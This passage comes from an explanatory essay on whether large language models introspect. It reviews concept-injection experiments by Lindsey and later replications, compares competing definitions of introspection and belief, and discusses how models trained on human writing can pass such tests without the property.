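A trial counted as a success only if the model answered coherently, reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1, which performed best along with Opus 4, succeeded on about 20% of trials with the most effective layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the standard Claude models reported an injected thought. In one odd failure, a model injected with "ocean" denied detecting anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

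Lindsey tested some simpler explanations. The injections didn't make the model say yes more often to unrelated questions, which counts against a general bias toward yes. Lindsey also tested whether the model claimed to detect a thought just to have an excuse to talk about the concept. When invited to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, the model still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials. But the result depended on how Lindsey explained the experiment to the model. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the rate of positive answers from 20% to 42%, but just two of the 50 answers suggested introspection.

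Lindsey leaves open whether models have subjective experience or human-like self-awareness, and doesn't try to identify the mechanism. The study also doesn't directly demonstrate the fourth criterion. Lindsey infers it, arguing that an urge to say "dust" isn't enough to make the model answer yes when asked about unexpected thoughts, so the model must have registered that something was unusual. The definition therefore makes one meaning of introspection precise, and the experiment provides inconclusive evidence that models sometimes introspect in that sense.

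Other researchers define introspection differently. The web version of *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* discusses a definition by Iulia Comșa and Murray Shanahan, who require only that a model's report of an internal state be accurate and caused by that state. By that definition, a model can introspect by reading its own transcript. Song and others require a method more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less, which rules out reading the transcript. These researchers could agree on every fact about what the model did and still disagree about whether it introspected.

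### Noticing that something is wrong

Later studies tested whether detecting an injection and naming the injected concept are one ability or two. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. In the layers that worked best, Qwen reported an injection 54% of the time and Llama 32%. Neither named the right concept more than 14% of the time in any layer. When Qwen named a wrong concept, the wrong concept was "apple" 75% of the time, whatever the researchers had injected.

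Lederman and Mahowald then made the models say the concept's name, such as "Bread", before the question. At one layer, this raised Qwen's rate of correct naming from 6% to 24%, while the detection rate never rose by more than about 11 percentage points. They conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then work out or guess what it is. Correct names may come from the injection itself, since a model with the pattern for "bread" in its activations is more likely to say "bread" anyway.

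*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) found an even wider gap in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that also processes images. The model reported 61% of injected concepts but named only 3.3%, fewer than it named when asked for the first word that came to mind.

The models may also have been biased towards answering yes. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) compared the question about injected thoughts with questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and concluded that a general shift towards "yes" confounds this kind of test in small models. Lederman and Mahowald's larger models showed little sign of this shift on plain questions. But in one setting that Lederman and Mahowald regard as good for detecting introspection, Qwen also answered 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported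 its own injected thoughts more often than either, so a bias towards agreeing with strange suggestions probably explains only part of the result.

A model that detects an injection and says "apple" fails Lindsey's standard for a successful trial, but Lederman and Mahowald count the detection as a kind of introspection. They compare it to an influential theory of human introspection, according to which people notice that something has happened in their minds and then make up an account of what it was.

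### Is noticing enough?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that accurate detection is not enough for introspection in a strong sense. Their example is a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations become unusually large, which could be accurate and grounded without monitoring the model's states as states. They therefore require a second-order process, which represents something about the model's own representations, such as that one of them is abnormal.

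Singh and colleagues also tested what the models were detecting. In Lindsey's experiment, every injection also makes the model's state unusual, so a correct answer doesn't show whether the model detected the injection or just the unusual state. They added trials with no injection, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often reported injected thoughts on these trials. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, neither model could reliably tell these trials from trials with an injection.

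This is good evidence that those models weren't detecting interventions specifically. It is weaker evidence that they don't introspect, because a system could represent its own states well without identifying where they came from. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this and add that a model could pass their harder test without any second-order process.

Zou and colleagues adopted Lindsey's four criteria and reached a more favourable conclusion. They showed models ten words, injected a pattern at one of them or at none, and asked for the position. A model that always picked a position would be right 10% of the time by chance.

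| Model | Right position, concept patterns | Right position, random patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.6% | 6.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.2% | 0.0% |

Zou and colleagues argue that a general detector of anomalies would have responded to the random patterns as well, because they were just as large. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers selected the concepts and not the random patterns. They searched a whole vocabulary for the 300 concepts that the models located best, then tested the models on 100 of these. We also can't tell from the results whether a misleading prompt would fool these models.

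Zou and colleagues then looked for the mechanism. One group of attention heads influenced whether a model reported a change, and one or two later heads helped select the position. When they restored the first group to its normal state, the model reported changes far less often, although the later heads still had information about the position. Zou and colleagues take this as indirect support for metacognitive representation, since the injection doesn't directly produce an answer. Singh and colleagues could reply that the mechanism is still a detector, even if it has two stages.

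More measurements of the same kind won't resolve this, because Zou and colleagues explicitly count detecting an internal anomaly as introspective access if it meets the other conditions. Singh and colleagues suggest evidence that might persuade both sides. If a model represents its own processing as abnormal, that representation should respond to various kinds of abnormality, and the model should use it for other purposes, such as expressing less confidence in its answers. We should also be able to distinguish the representation from simple cues such as large activations, by testing cases where activations are large without an intervention and cases where an intervention doesn't make them large. Testing these predictions would be construct validation in Cronbach and Meehl's sense, because each of them could fail.

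*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) also checks the measuring procedure by applying it to a model that other researchers had trained to report steering. The procedure separated trials with and without steering by 5.15 standard deviations. This shows that it can detect such reports when they exist, but not whether the trained model introspects.

### Four conditions for belief

Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed a comparable definition for belief in "Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs" (2024). They set four conditions for counting an internal representation as belief-like:

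- *Accuracy.* It mostly marks true statements as true, on subjects where we would expect the model to know the answers.
- *Coherence.* It treats related statements consistently, and so doesn't mark both a statement and its negation as true.
- *Uniformity.* It works in the same way across subjects, so that a method for reading the model's beliefs about geography also works for chemistry.
- *Use.* The model relies on it when producing its output.

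Herrmann and Levinstein's use condition corresponds roughly to Lindsey's grounding, because both require a causal connection. Their accuracy condition concerns whether the representation is right about the world, while Lindsey's concerns whether the model is right about itself. Herrmann and Levinstein don't require the model to be able to report its beliefs, which many animals probably couldn't do.

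Lindsey's criteria for introspection have no equivalent of the uniformity that Herrmann and Levinstein require of belief. In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an unexpected word into the model's response and then asked whether it had meant to say it. Claude Opus 4.1 usually said the word was an accident, but was more likely to call it intentional if Lindsey had injected the matching concept beforehand. This worked best in a layer slightly over halfway through the network, whereas the injected-thoughts experiment worked best about two-thirds of the way through. Lindsey infers that models use several separate mechanisms. That doesn't matter under Lindsey's criteria, but it would count against introspection if uniformity were required.

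We can apply the four conditions to the ring by asking whether a device has a belief-like representation of the token's position. The position we read from the device should usually be right and should never put the token on two squares at once. The representation should have the same form whether the problem is about squares or about people passing a parcel, and changing the representation should change the answer. These conditions don't limit how complicated a method we may use to read the position, so someone who accepts all four still has to choose which alignment maps to allow.

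### Passing without the property

Biologists who want to know whether an animal feels pain look for markers such as tending a wound or giving up food to avoid an injury. Unlike a crab, a language model has learned from written accounts of how people behave when they are hurt, so it may show these markers whether or not it feels pain. The philosophers Jonathan Birch and Kristin Andrews call this the gaming problem. It can arise even if nobody is trying to cheat and developers haven't seen the test, because ordinary human writing already describes most of the markers that anyone would think of using.

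Lindsey's experiment handles this problem unusually well. If a model were only imitating people who describe strange thoughts, it should report them equally often with and without an injection. The models made no false reports, which rules out mere imitation as the explanation for their basic claim to have detected something. But they also described how the injected thoughts felt, and Lindsey warns that these details may be embellishments. The experiment therefore supports only part of such a reply, and the model may have borrowed the rest from human writing.

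Tests of a network's internals are harder to pass by imitation, but training shapes the internals too. To predict what a character in a story will say, a model may need to represent what the character believes, or that the character is in pain. Such a representation could meet all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions. For instance, if most writers assert what is true, a representation of what writers would assert will be accurate, fairly coherent, uniform across subjects and useful for predicting text. To distinguish it from the model's own belief, we would need to test the model on subjects where most writers are wrong and the model has good evidence that they are.

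Developers can also train directly for an internal test. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) reports that a small model, DeepSeek-7B, learned to identify injected concepts that had not appeared in its training. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues) mentions another trained model that detected up to 95.5% of injections with no false reports. A trained ability can still be real, since people also learn to describe their feelings by practising. But training may instead produce a narrow detector that serves only this task, which is why Singh and colleagues tested only models without such training. We couldn't tell from a higher score whether a model had gained a real ability or a narrow detector.

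We also need a reason to think that a particular internal marker accompanies the property. To validate a marker of pain in the human brain, scientists compare it with what people say and do when they are hurt. The gaming problem makes this kind of evidence unreliable for language models.
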